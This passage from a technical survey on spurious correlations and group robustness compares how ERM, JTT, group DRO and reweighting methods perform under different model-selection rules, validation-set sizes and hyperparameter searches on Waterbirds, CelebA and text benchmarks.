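The best epochs in the table exaggerate the differences between the methods. Group subsampling leaves only 224 Waterbirds images, and its epochs took a median of 5 minutes across the datasets, compared with 39 for ERM. If an epoch is one pass through the remaining images, as the shorter times suggest, 175 epochs amount to about 39,000 image draws, or roughly 8 epochs on the full training set, and all 360 epochs amount to only 17. Group subsampling may therefore look stable partly because it trained for less time.

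Group reweighting can reach similar worst-group accuracy (WGA) at very different stopping times, not only at the third epoch. Its five best hyperparameter settings on Waterbirds stopped after 89 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 101, yet their WGA ranged only from 85.4% to 87.6%. The best stopping time depends on the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, so the developer has to tune all four together.

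### How much of the majority an early stop leaves out

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early-stopped reweighting is itself a kind of subsampling. Reweighting draws examples with replacement, so by the time training stops, the network may have seen every minority example but only some of the majority. If a group has $N$ examples, the expected number of different ones it has seen after $k$ draws is

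$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right) \approx N\left(1 - e^{-k/N}\right).$$

From this formula, they conclude that the best group-reweighting model on CelebA, which they say stopped after 3 epochs, had seen only 44% of majority examples. That percentage appears to be for one epoch. If an epoch has as many draws as the training set has images, each of the four groups gets about 40,700 draws per epoch. The majority groups are 71,629 non-blond women and 66,874 non-blond men, so the network would see 44% of these images after one epoch and 83% after three. Their list of best hyperparameters also gives 6.2 epochs for CelebA and 3 for Waterbirds. After 6.2 epochs, the network would have seen about 97% of the non-blond images.

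On CelebA, then, the best model had trained on most of the majority. The comparison with subsampling works better on Waterbirds, where three epochs cover about 64% of landbirds on land. Even there, the larger difference is in repetition, since training draws each waterbird on land about 64 times in those three epochs and each landbird on land about once. The network can memorise minority images it sees so often, which is a more convincing reason to stop early.

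### Collapse in fine-tuned models

Most models in these experiments start from pretrained weights, and better pretraining does not remove the problem. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on CivilComments. They balanced the classes in several ways and trained to completion, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

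LaBonte and colleagues found that class reweighting led to a "catastrophic collapse" on CelebA and CivilComments, in which worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without any balancing. This happened whether they drew the rare class more often or raised its weight in the loss. They believe that the networks overfitted the minority group within the rare class, such as the blond men in CelebA. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent most of the drop.

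Class subsampling avoided the collapse on CelebA but reduced WGA on Waterbirds. The difference depends on which class contains the small groups. Equalising the classes on CelebA keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds it removes more than two thirds of the landbirds, leaving only about 56 of the 184 on water. LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried discarding only part of the larger class and balancing the rest by reweighting. This did better than the other balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It also lessened the collapse on CelebA, but class subsampling still did better there.

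Tuning with validation group labels can hide this weakness of reweighting. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method this way, class reweighting reached 82.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 79.9% for class subsampling. In LaBonte and colleagues' long training runs, subsampling did better than reweighting.

The collapse also matters for JTT, which assumes that a briefly trained network does badly on minority groups. If the first network trains with class reweighting, its WGA may be high early and fall later, so its early mistakes would be a poor guide to the minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that JTT's assumption may hold only with appropriate class balancing.

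### When average accuracy stops training too soon or too late

Many training pipelines stop automatically when validation accuracy, usually the average, has not improved for a set number of epochs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show how this can fail. They trained a network on Waterbirds and tracked its validation accuracy separately for birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. At first the network relied on the background. When it began to unlearn this, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds kept rising, but accuracy on matching backgrounds fell for many epochs before it recovered.

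Average accuracy fell as well. Matching backgrounds carry 95% of the weight, so a 1-point loss there cancels a 19-point gain on mismatched ones. The drop in average accuracy could trigger an automatic stopping rule just as the worst group was improving.

Liu and colleagues report the opposite error, in which tuning hyperparameters for average validation accuracy typically selected models trained for more epochs and with weaker weight decay than tuning for WGA did. They observed this with CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT, which give extra weight to difficult examples. This weight keeps its effect only if training is limited or regularisation is strong. As the effect fades, the model becomes more like an ERM model, which tends to have higher average accuracy and lower WGA.

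The two findings are compatible if they concern different situations. An automatic rule can stop a run too soon, during a temporary dip, so that later checkpoints never exist. When a developer compares checkpoints from long runs of a method that relies on weights, the danger is choosing one that is too late. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but it fits Idrissi and colleagues' best epochs on Waterbirds, which were late for ERM and very early for group reweighting.

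In both situations, using the spurious correlation raises a model's average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regularised linear regression has a similar trade-off, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test and training data come from the same distribution. A larger validation set with the same mix of groups would measure that advantage more precisely but would not remove it.

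## How much accuracy the validation labels buy

To measure how much validation group labels help model selection, researchers choose from the same candidates twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. The benefit of the labels is the difference in test WGA between the two chosen models. The two main comparisons of this kind date from 2021 and use ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, which were standard networks at the time. In both, worst-group selection raised test WGA by more than 10 points for every method.

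### Three methods on the image datasets

Liu and colleagues compared the two rules for CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT. The table gives test WGA in percent. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| Method and dataset | Average-accuracy selection | Worst-group selection | Points gained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO, Waterbirds | 62.0 | 75.9 | 13.9 | 1.22 |
| LfF, Waterbirds | 44.1 | 78.0 | 33.9 | 1.77 |
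| JTT, Waterbirds | 62.5 | 86.7 | 24.2 | 1.39 |
| CVaR DRO, CelebA | 36.1 | 64.4 | 28.3 | 1.78 |
| LfF, CelebA | 24.4 | 77.2 | 52.8 | 3.16 |
| JTT, CelebA | 40.6 | 81.1 | 40.5 | 2.00 |

When selected by average accuracy, all three methods did worse than the ERM model that Liu and colleagues had tuned for WGA, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. JTT's 62.5% and 40.6% are close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ERM with standard settings and full-length training, so without the validation labels JTT lost nearly all its advantage over ordinary training. On CelebA, all three methods scored below 50% on their worst group, which is less than random guessing would get on any group.

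The size of the drops on Waterbirds is surprising because half the images in the official validation set have mismatched backgrounds, so a plain average over that set would penalise a model like LfF's, with 44.1% accuracy on its worst group. Liu and colleagues may have weighted the average by each group's share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do for test accuracy.

Worst-group selection lowers average accuracy. Across the four datasets, JTT's average accuracy with worst-group selection was a mean of 4.2 points below each dataset's best average accuracy. The largest gap was on CelebA, where JTT averaged 88.0% and ERM 95.6%.

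### The Price of Unawareness

The Price of Unawareness expresses the loss from average-accuracy selection as a ratio. If $c_{\text{avg}}$ is the candidate with the highest average validation accuracy, the price is

$$\frac{\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathrm{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f_c)}{\mathrm{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f_{c_{\text{avg}}})}.$$

The numerator is the best test WGA among the candidates, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also use as the benchmark for perfect selection. A ratio of 1 means that selecting by average accuracy lost no WGA, and a ratio of 2 means that it chose a model with half the best candidate's WGA.

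The ratios in the table above are lower bounds on what they would be if each numerator came from the best candidate on the test set. The table's numerators come from models chosen on the validation set, and the best candidate on the test set is at least as good. With that candidate, the ratio would be at least 1.39 for JTT on Waterbirds, 2.00 for JTT on CelebA, and 3.16 for LfF on CelebA.

Losses of different sizes can give similar ratios. CVaR DRO on CelebA and LfF on Waterbirds have almost the same ratio, but CVaR DRO lost 28 points and LfF lost 34. The ratio also rises steeply when its denominator is small, as with LfF on CelebA.

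### Seven methods on four datasets

Idrissi and colleagues ran a larger comparison. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random hyperparameter settings, trained each setting five times and averaged the results. They report the WGA each method reached with worst-group selection and how far it fell with average-accuracy selection, both averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The third column is the WGA minus that drop.

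| Method | Training group labels | Average-accuracy selection | Worst-group selection | Points gained | Price, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 57.9 | 73.5 | 15.6 | 1.27 |
| JTT | No | 54.4 | 74.1 | 19.7 | 1.36 |
| Class reweighting | No | 63.1 | 76.2 | 13.1 | 1.21 |
| Class subsampling | No | 45.2 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 1.54 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 61.2 | 78.4 | 17.2 | 1.28 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 68.4 | 78.8 | 10.4 | 1.15 |
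| Group DRO | Yes | 65.6 | 80.5 | 14.9 | 1.23 |

JTT beat ERM by 0.6 points when models were selected by worst-group accuracy but trailed it by 3.5 when they were selected by average accuracy. Moving from ERM selected by average accuracy to JTT selected by worst-group accuracy adds 16.2 points, of which 15.6 come from changing the selection rule for ERM and 0.6 from then replacing ERM with JTT.

The selection rule still mattered when methods trained with group labels. Selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy about as much for group DRO as for ERM, and more for group reweighting. Group DRO and group reweighting can both produce good models early in training and worse ones later, so they still need a rule that picks the good ones.

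### Validation labels against training labels

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and "not so much during training". Their results for ERM and group DRO allow a direct test of this conclusion.

| | Average-accuracy selection | Worst-group selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no training group labels | 57.9 | 73.5 |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 65.6 | 80.5 |

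ERM with validation labels beats group DRO without them by 7.9 points. It also beats group subsampling by 5.1 points, and group subsampling is the best of the methods with training labels when models are selected by average accuracy. On these averages, a developer who could have group labels in only one of the two sets would do better to have them in the validation set. The validation sets are also smaller, so they need fewer labels.

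But training labels still help. Switching from ERM to group DRO gains 7.7 points with average-accuracy selection and 7.0 with worst-group selection, so a developer who has validation labels would still get almost the full benefit of training labels. "Not so much" therefore understates their value, although validation labels contributed about twice as many points.

The averages also hide differences between datasets. With worst-group selection, group DRO beat ERM by 10.4 points on MultiNLI, 8.6 on CivilComments and 7.2 on CelebA, but by only 1.6 on Waterbirds, where its standard deviation was 3.4. Training labels may have made no difference on Waterbirds, but they clearly did on MultiNLI, where no other method in the comparison came within 8 points of group DRO.

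Idrissi and colleagues suggest a reason. Negation words appear in only a small proportion of MultiNLI's sentence pairs, so a classifier must learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups completely removes a fairly mild correlation but discards or neglects much of the data, whereas group DRO can adjust the weights more gently.

The case of training labels without validation labels is somewhat artificial, because anyone with a labelled training set can hold out part of it for model selection. This is difficult for very small groups. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set would contain only about 11 waterbirds on land, so each one would change the group's measured accuracy by 9 points. The same share of the CelebA training set would contain about 277 blond men. The 65.6% for group DRO therefore shows how much the wrong selection rule can hurt accuracy, more than a limit on what training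 labels can achieve.

How a method uses training group labels also matters. Liu and colleagues used the true labels to upweight every training example whose attribute breaks the spurious correlation. This reached 75.9% WGA on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT, which used no training group labels. On CelebA, the upweighted examples included 71,629 non-blond women, already the largest group, along with the 1,387 blond men.

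### How JTT's lead disappeared

Liu and colleagues reported that JTT's worst-group accuracy was on average 16.2 points higher than ERM's across four datasets. A few months later, Idrissi and colleagues found a difference of 0.6 points in JTT's favor on the same datasets. Both teams chose ERM and JTT models by worst-group validation accuracy, so the selection rule cannot explain why their results differ.

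| Dataset | ERM, Liu and colleagues | ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | JTT, Liu and colleagues | JTT, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 75.6 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 61.3 | 69.3 | 67.8 |

Most of the change came from ERM, whose average rose by 12.3 points while JTT's fell by 3.3. JTT's remaining lead comes entirely from CivilComments, where it beat ERM by 6.5 points. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other, and on CelebA JTT did worse.

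The best-known claim about JTT is that it closes most of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. The current version of the paper by Liu and colleagues gives 75%, while the abstract on the conference proceedings page gives 85%. Their results support the lower figure, since JTT closed 75% of the gap on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments, an average of 75%. They also note that simple class balancing did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so closing the gap there may not require finding the hidden groups.

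In Idrissi and colleagues' results, JTT beats ERM by an average of 0.6 points, about 9% of the 7-point gap between ERM and group DRO. The percentage of the gap that a method closes depends as much on the ERM baseline as on the method. If ERM is poorly tuned, the gap is wide and much of it is easy to close.

### Epochs, seeds and search size

Longer training does not explain the stronger ERM results. Idrissi and colleagues allowed up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA, compared with 300 and 50 in the earlier experiments, but their best ERM models stopped at about 257 and 40 epochs, within the earlier limits. The same is true on both text datasets.

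Random variation between runs is also too small to explain the difference on CelebA. The two papers' ERM results are 32.5 points apart, and Idrissi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for ERM over five runs. Within their experiments, however, JTT's 4.1-point deficit against ERM on CelebA could easily be chance, because JTT had a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

The hyperparameter search is a much better explanation. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and weight decay for ERM on CelebA and chose 0.0001 for both. Idrissi and colleagues chose the same learning rate and batch size (128) but a weight decay of 0.1. Liu and colleagues had not tried that weight decay with that learning rate.

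Weight decay acts together with the learning rate. Leaving momentum aside, each step of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ changes the parameters as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. This fraction was $10^{-5}$ for the better ERM model and $10^{-8}$ for the model that Liu and colleagues chose, and it never exceeded $10^{-6}$ in their search. Idrissi and colleagues' five best ERM settings on CelebA all had a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.001. All five scored at least 75.4%, and none was in Liu and colleagues' search.

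This evidence is strong but indirect. It also fits poorly with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which ERM got only 37.8% on CelebA with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001. Stronger weight decay evidently does not help ERM at every learning rate. Running the missing combination in Liu and colleagues' code would show whether it accounts for the whole difference.

On Waterbirds, batch size may matter more. The best ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues used batches of 4 images, compared with 64 in the earlier experiments. Its 257 epochs amount to about 309,000 parameter updates, while 300 epochs with batches of 64 would give only about 22,500. A limit on epochs is therefore a poor guide to how much training a network has had.

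The number of settings tried matters because good ones may be uncommon. At least 5 of the 50 ERM settings on CelebA reached 75.4%. If a tenth of all settings do as well, a search of $n$ random settings misses them all with probability $0.9^n$, which is 73% for 3 settings, 19% for 16 and about 0.5% for 50. The three pairs in the earlier search were not random, but a search that small can easily miss the good settings if its range is poorly chosen.

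The earlier search also covered more settings for JTT than for ERM, which may explain part of JTT's lead. On Waterbirds, ERM had three hyperparameter pairs, while JTT combined the same three pairs with three values of $T$ and several upweighting factors.

Giving every method 50 settings removes that advantage but favors ERM. On the image datasets, ERM's grid of learning rates, weight decays and batch sizes has 105 combinations. JTT's two extra hyperparameters raise this to 1,890. Fifty random settings can cover almost half of ERM's grid but less than 3% of JTT's.

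This may be why JTT lost to ERM on CelebA. Liu and colleagues point out that JTT should do at least as well as ERM with a large enough validation set, because an upweighting factor of 1 turns JTT into ERM. But Idrissi and colleagues tried no factor below 4. JTT also took nearly twice as long per epoch, so a developer could test about twice as many ERM settings in the same computing time.

JTT's drop on MultiNLI may have a different cause, the choice of optimiser. Liu and colleagues let JTT's two networks use different optimisers and got the best results with plain stochastic gradient descent for the first and AdamW for the second, whereas Idrissi and colleagues trained their text models only with AdamW.

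### Labels in the validation set only: a 2023 benchmark

Yang and colleagues provide a third set of results for models trained without group labels and chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. For each method, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, then retrained with the best setting using three random seeds. For image datasets, they varied the learning rate and batch size but not weight decay. The table gives the resulting test WGA, with standard deviations for the two image datasets.

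| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 69.5 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| JTT | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 66.0 ± 11.9 | 68.4 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 62.2 ± 3.1 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| LfF | 74.7 ± 1.0 | 53.0 ± 4.3 | 63.6 | 50.3 | 60.4 |
| Class reweighting | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.9 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 72.9 |

JTT's average lead over ERM was 2.6 points, and more than three quarters of it came from CelebA, where JTT's results varied widely. Class reweighting, which needs no group labels in training and has no hyperparameters beyond ERM's, beat JTT by 5.5 points, and by 2.1 points in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. DFR did better than any method in the table on both image datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 86.3% on CelebA, but it uses the validation set for training as well as selection.

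These results are consistent with earlier differences coming from the hyperparameter search. Without tuned weight decay, ERM scored 57.6% on CelebA, much closer to Liu and colleagues' 47.2% than to 79.7%. On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues used batches of at least 64 images and trained for 5,000 updates, and ERM again scored far below 85.5%.

The search suited JTT even less. The learning rate was never below 0.0001, but Liu and colleagues had chosen 0.00001 for JTT on both image datasets. The first network also trained for at least a fifth of the run's updates, which on CelebA means at least 6,000, compared with about 1,270 in the original experiments. The search therefore excluded the settings that had given JTT its best published results, so a low JTT score in this benchmark is weak evidence against the method. A low ERM score in the original paper was similarly weak evidence for JTT.

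The benchmark also gives a different estimate of how much training labels help. With labels in both sets, group DRO averaged 78.6% over the four datasets and ERM 65.6%, a gap of 13.0 points instead of 7.0. The absolute scores are optimistic because Yang and colleagues selected models by WGA on the test set for this comparison, but they did so for both methods. Training labels seem to help more when ERM has had a weaker search.

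Small differences in this benchmark are unreliable. On MultiNLI, ERM scored 66.8% with the setting selected on the test set and 69.5% with the setting selected on the validation set. Selecting on the test set should give the higher score, so the reversal probably comes from retraining the chosen setting with new seeds.

### The choice of checkpoint alone

Yang and colleagues also measured the loss from using average accuracy only to decide where to stop each run, with the hyperparameters already fixed. Averaged over many methods, the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy had a lower test WGA than the best checkpoint in the same run, by 18.6 points on CelebA, 13.7 on CivilComments, 7.2 on Waterbirds and 3.7 on MultiNLI. The average gap across the four datasets was 10.8 points.

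This is smaller than the losses Idrissi and colleagues found for six of their seven methods, which ranged from 13.1 to 24.4 points. The exception was group subsampling, which lost 10.4 points. A smaller loss is expected when the rule has fewer decisions to get wrong. Much of the value of validation labels may therefore come from choosing when to stop training, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to give an exact share.

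The loss on Waterbirds was modest, probably because its validation set is balanced and Yang and colleagues report plain averages. On CelebA, whose validation set is not balanced in this way, the loss was more than twice as large.

The average loss across all 12 datasets was 10.2 points. The loss was only 1.9 points on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which even the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training data. It was 30.9 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and 19.9 on MIMICNotes, where models use hospital notes to predict deaths. About 90% of the examples in these two medical datasets belong to one class, so a model can have high average accuracy while missing most of the rare class.

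Class labels are enough to reveal that kind of failure. In the same experiments, selecting by worst-class accuracy lost much less than selecting by average accuracy. The gains from group labels in this section are relative to average-accuracy selection, and they would be smaller against a better rule that also needs no group labels.

### Newer pretrained networks

The choice of pretrained network can matter as much as the selection rule. Yang and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds from several pretrained versions of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network than ResNet-50, and chose models by worst-group validation accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million labelled images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags.

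They did not repeat these runs with average-accuracy selection, so it is unclear whether validation labels add fewer points on a better pretrained network. JTT does seem to help less there. With the network pretrained on Instagram images, JTT scored 81.2%, slightly below ERM.

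## How large and how representative the validation set must be

The gains in the previous section came from validation sets with well over a hundred examples in every group. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports that the Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. It also reports that the smallest group in the CelebA validation set is blond men, with 182 examples. A developer who has to pay for group labels will want to know how small these groups can be before worst-group selection starts to pick bad models.

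### The error in one group's accuracy

Suppose a model would correctly classify a fraction $a_g$ of all the examples that could ever turn up in group $g$. A validation set contains only $n_g$ of them, so the measured accuracy $\hat a_g$ varies from one random sample to another, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat a_g) = \sqrt{\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}}.$$

If a model's true accuracy on waterbirds on land is 85%, measuring it on 133 images gives a standard error of 3.1 points. About 95% of validation sets this size would give a measured accuracy between 79% and 91%. A set a tenth as large would have about 13 waterbirds on land, so the standard error would be 9.9 points and one image would change the measured accuracy by 7.7 points.

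The size of the smallest group in the validation set matters much more than the size of the whole set. CelebA's validation set is nearly 17 times as large as Waterbirds', but its smallest group has only 37% more examples. If accuracy on the smallest group is 85%, the standard error of that estimate is 2.6 points for CelebA and 3.1 for Waterbirds.

Test results have the same kind of error. Sagawa and colleagues report standard deviations of 2.3 points for group DRO's WGA on CelebA and 3.7 points for ERM's, matching the formula's values for the 180 blond men in the test set. Even with perfect model selection, a 2-point difference between two methods on CelebA would not show which is better.

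### The lowest group and the best candidate

Worst-group selection takes the minimum over groups and then the maximum over candidates. Each step introduces a bias.

The minimum is too low on average. Let $g^\star$ be the group on which a model is truly worst. In any validation set, the lowest measured accuracy is at most the measured accuracy on $g^\star$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{g} \hat a_g\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat a_{g^\star}\big] = a_{g^\star} = \mathrm{WGA}.$$

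Validation worst-group accuracy underestimates the true value most when several groups have similar accuracy, because any of them can come out lowest by chance. For a model with a true accuracy of 85% on both groups of waterbirds and a much higher accuracy on landbirds, a normal approximation gives an average validation worst-group accuracy of about 83.3% on the official Waterbirds validation set and about 79% on a set a tenth as large. A second model, with a true accuracy of 84% on waterbirds on land and 95% on every other group, would average about 84% on the official set. Selecting by validation worst-group accuracy therefore tends to favor the second model, although the first has the higher true worst-group accuracy.

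Taking the highest score among the candidates creates the opposite bias, making the estimate too high. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 85% on waterbirds on land, their worst group, and make independent errors. The highest score among them on the 133 validation images from that group would be about 92% or 93%. The winning validation score is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will do in use, which is one reason to keep a separate test set.

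The errors of real candidates are correlated, because all candidates are tested on the same validation images and neighbouring checkpoints of one run mostly get the same ones wrong. If two models are equally accurate, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n_g}$, where $d$ is the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right. With $d = 10\%$ and 133 images, this is 2.7 points, compared with 4.4 for two models that err independently at 85% accuracy. Treating the errors of similar candidates as independent therefore understates how reliable the comparison between them is.

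### A bound for many candidates

A union bound limits the total error without any assumption about how the candidates are related. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from its expected value, and adds up the failure probabilities over all $K$ candidates and all groups. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured group accuracy of every candidate is within

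$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2K|\mathcal{G}|/\delta\right)}{2\,n_{\min}}}$$

of its true value, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest. Each candidate's measured minimum is then also within $\varepsilon$ of its true WGA, so the chosen model's WGA is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best candidate.

The ERM search on Waterbirds described earlier could produce up to 900 candidates. With four groups, $n_{\min} = 133$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 21 points, so the bound guarantees only that selection loses no more than 42 points of WGA. With 13 examples in the smallest group, $\varepsilon$ is 68 points, so the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

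The bound is this loose for two reasons. First, Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible accuracy, so even for one model and one group it gives a margin of 12 points, compared with 6 from the standard error. Second, the sum over candidates counts all 900 checkpoints as separate sources of error, although most are nearly identical.

The formula is more useful for comparing how the number of candidates and the size of the smallest group affect $\varepsilon$. The number of candidates appears only inside the logarithm, so going from 100 candidates to 900 raises $\varepsilon$ from 19 points to 21. Cutting the smallest group to a tenth of its size more than triples $\varepsilon$. Losing minority examples is therefore a bigger concern than trying too many hyperparameter settings.

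### Experiments with fewer labels

Liu and colleagues tested how much JTT depends on the size of the validation set by tuning it on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets. The table gives the test WGA in percent. The group sizes and standard errors are calculated on the assumption that the reduced sets were random samples.

| | Full | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
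| Waterbirds on land | 133 | 27 | 13 | 7 |
| Standard error at 85% accuracy | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| **JTT's WGA on Waterbirds** | 86.7 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 76.0 |
| Blond men | 182 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| Standard error at 85% accuracy | 2.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| **JTT's WGA on CelebA** | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.2 |

The caption to these results reports the drop at a twentieth of the validation set for CelebA, but the figures show it for Waterbirds. The paper's main text agrees with the figures, since it describes worst-group accuracy as still high with 119 validation examples on Waterbirds (a tenth of the set) and 993 on CelebA (a twentieth).

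A tenth of the Waterbirds labels did as well as all of them, which is surprising given a standard error of 10 points. This is probably mainly because the candidates differ so much. JTT tuned for average accuracy had a WGA of 62.5%, 24 points below the model that worst-group selection found. If two such models err independently, a comparison on 13 images would put them in the wrong order only about 7% of the time, and one on 133 images almost never. A small validation set can therefore still rule out the bad models. It is much worse at ranking the good ones, but picking the wrong one of those lowers WGA only slightly.

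Chance may also have affected these results. Liu and colleagues report one result for each size, without error bars, and the dip to 84.0% with a fifth of the validation set, followed by a recovery with a tenth, looks like chance. On CelebA, the rise from 81.1% to 82.2% amounts to two more blond men classified correctly in the test set.

The worst result in the table, 76.0% on Waterbirds, came from selecting with group labels for a twentieth of the validation set, or about 60 images. That is still 13.5 points higher than JTT got by selecting on average accuracy over the full set, which needs no group labels.

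Other methods lost less WGA when they had fewer labels. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) proposes CROIS, which retrains a network's last layer on half of the labelled validation examples and uses the other half for model selection. When the labels were cut to 5%, its WGA fell from 90.9% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 88.5% to 87.3% on CelebA. The paper compares CROIS with Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses validation labels to learn to predict the groups of training examples. The WGA of that method fell from 89.0% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 89.8% to 86.7% on CelebA.

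These results do not isolate the effect of model selection, because both methods also train on the labels. Nguyen and colleagues also had to tune CROIS further for the smaller sets, whereas their main results use default settings. They took their JTT figures from Liu and colleagues, so those figures are not a second test of JTT.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar tested selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) with as little as 1% of the group labels. SELF finetunes the last layer on examples selected without group labels, and uses group labels only to choose among the resulting models. Finetuning uses half the validation set, and 1% of the other half is 6 examples on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They describe SELF as robust even with this few labels, and say its performance drops less than that of DFR, which uses the group labels for retraining.

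Six examples are too few to measure WGA over four groups. A random six from Waterbirds would include 0.7 waterbirds on land on average, and a random 99 from CelebA would have a 40% chance of including no blond men. The more likely explanation is that nearly all of SELF's candidates were good. The best version of the method has only 27 hyperparameter settings to choose from, and on Waterbirds even a version that finetunes on randomly picked examples reached 91.1%. But JTT's search includes many models that are little better than ordinary ERM. The number of labels a developer needs therefore depends on how much the candidates differ, as well as on the number of groups.

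### The mix of groups in the validation set

The Waterbirds experiments use an unusually favourable validation set. Sagawa and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the original training photographs for validation and split each bird type in this set evenly between the two backgrounds, although landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by 933 to 266.

A validation set of the same size, but with the training set's mix of groups, would have had only about 14 waterbirds on land, roughly the number in the tenth-size set above. A developer who split off validation data at random would therefore need some 1,200 labelled images to get about as many waterbirds on land as Liu and colleagues had in 119.

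Sagawa and colleagues say they balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set so that they could compare training methods with stable hyperparameters, and that they expect tuning on a skewed set to be harder and noisier. They could balance it only because they made the images themselves. They could not extend MultiNLI, so they pooled the public data and put 20% of it in the validation set. This gave the smallest group 613 validation examples, compared with about 150 in the dataset's usual 5% development set.

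The balance also gives plain validation accuracy some group information, unless the average is reweighted to the training proportions. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they reweighted it, so their 24-point gain for JTT on Waterbirds could be relative to either average.

LaBonte and colleagues' experiments indicate that the validation set's mix of groups can improve WGA even without group labels. They trained models with ERM on Waterbirds, with and without half of the validation set added to the training data, and used no group labels. The extra 600 images increased the number of birds on mismatched backgrounds from 240 to about 540 and raised WGA from 72.4% to 81.6%. On CelebA, where the validation set has roughly the same mix as the training set, adding half of it raised WGA only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

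*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) criticises earlier evaluations for using validation sets with many minority examples, which makes tuning artificially easy. The study compares five methods for correcting image classifiers, including group DRO and DFR, when data is scarce and a very strong spurious correlation is also present in the validation set. Delzer and Bender conclude that the shortage of minority validation examples made model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable, which they consider a significant obstacle to using such methods where safety is critical.

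Very small validation groups make model selection unreliable. With two validation examples, the measured accuracy on a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one model has a true accuracy of 60% on that group, another has 90%, and they err independently, the worse model ties with or beats the better one 45% of the time.

Developers can fix this by looking for minority examples instead of labelling at random. Nguyen and colleagues suggest filtering by class first, since class labels are already available. On CelebA, a developer could label the gender of all 3,056 blond people in the validation set, which would find all 182 blond men. Another 400 random images of people who are not blond would add about 200 women and 200 men. The developer would then have at least 180 examples in every group for about 3,500 labels instead of 19,867. Changing the group proportions does not distort worst-group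 selection, because each group's accuracy is computed separately. The examples within each group must still resemble those the model will be used on.

### Wrong, missing and unsuspected attributes

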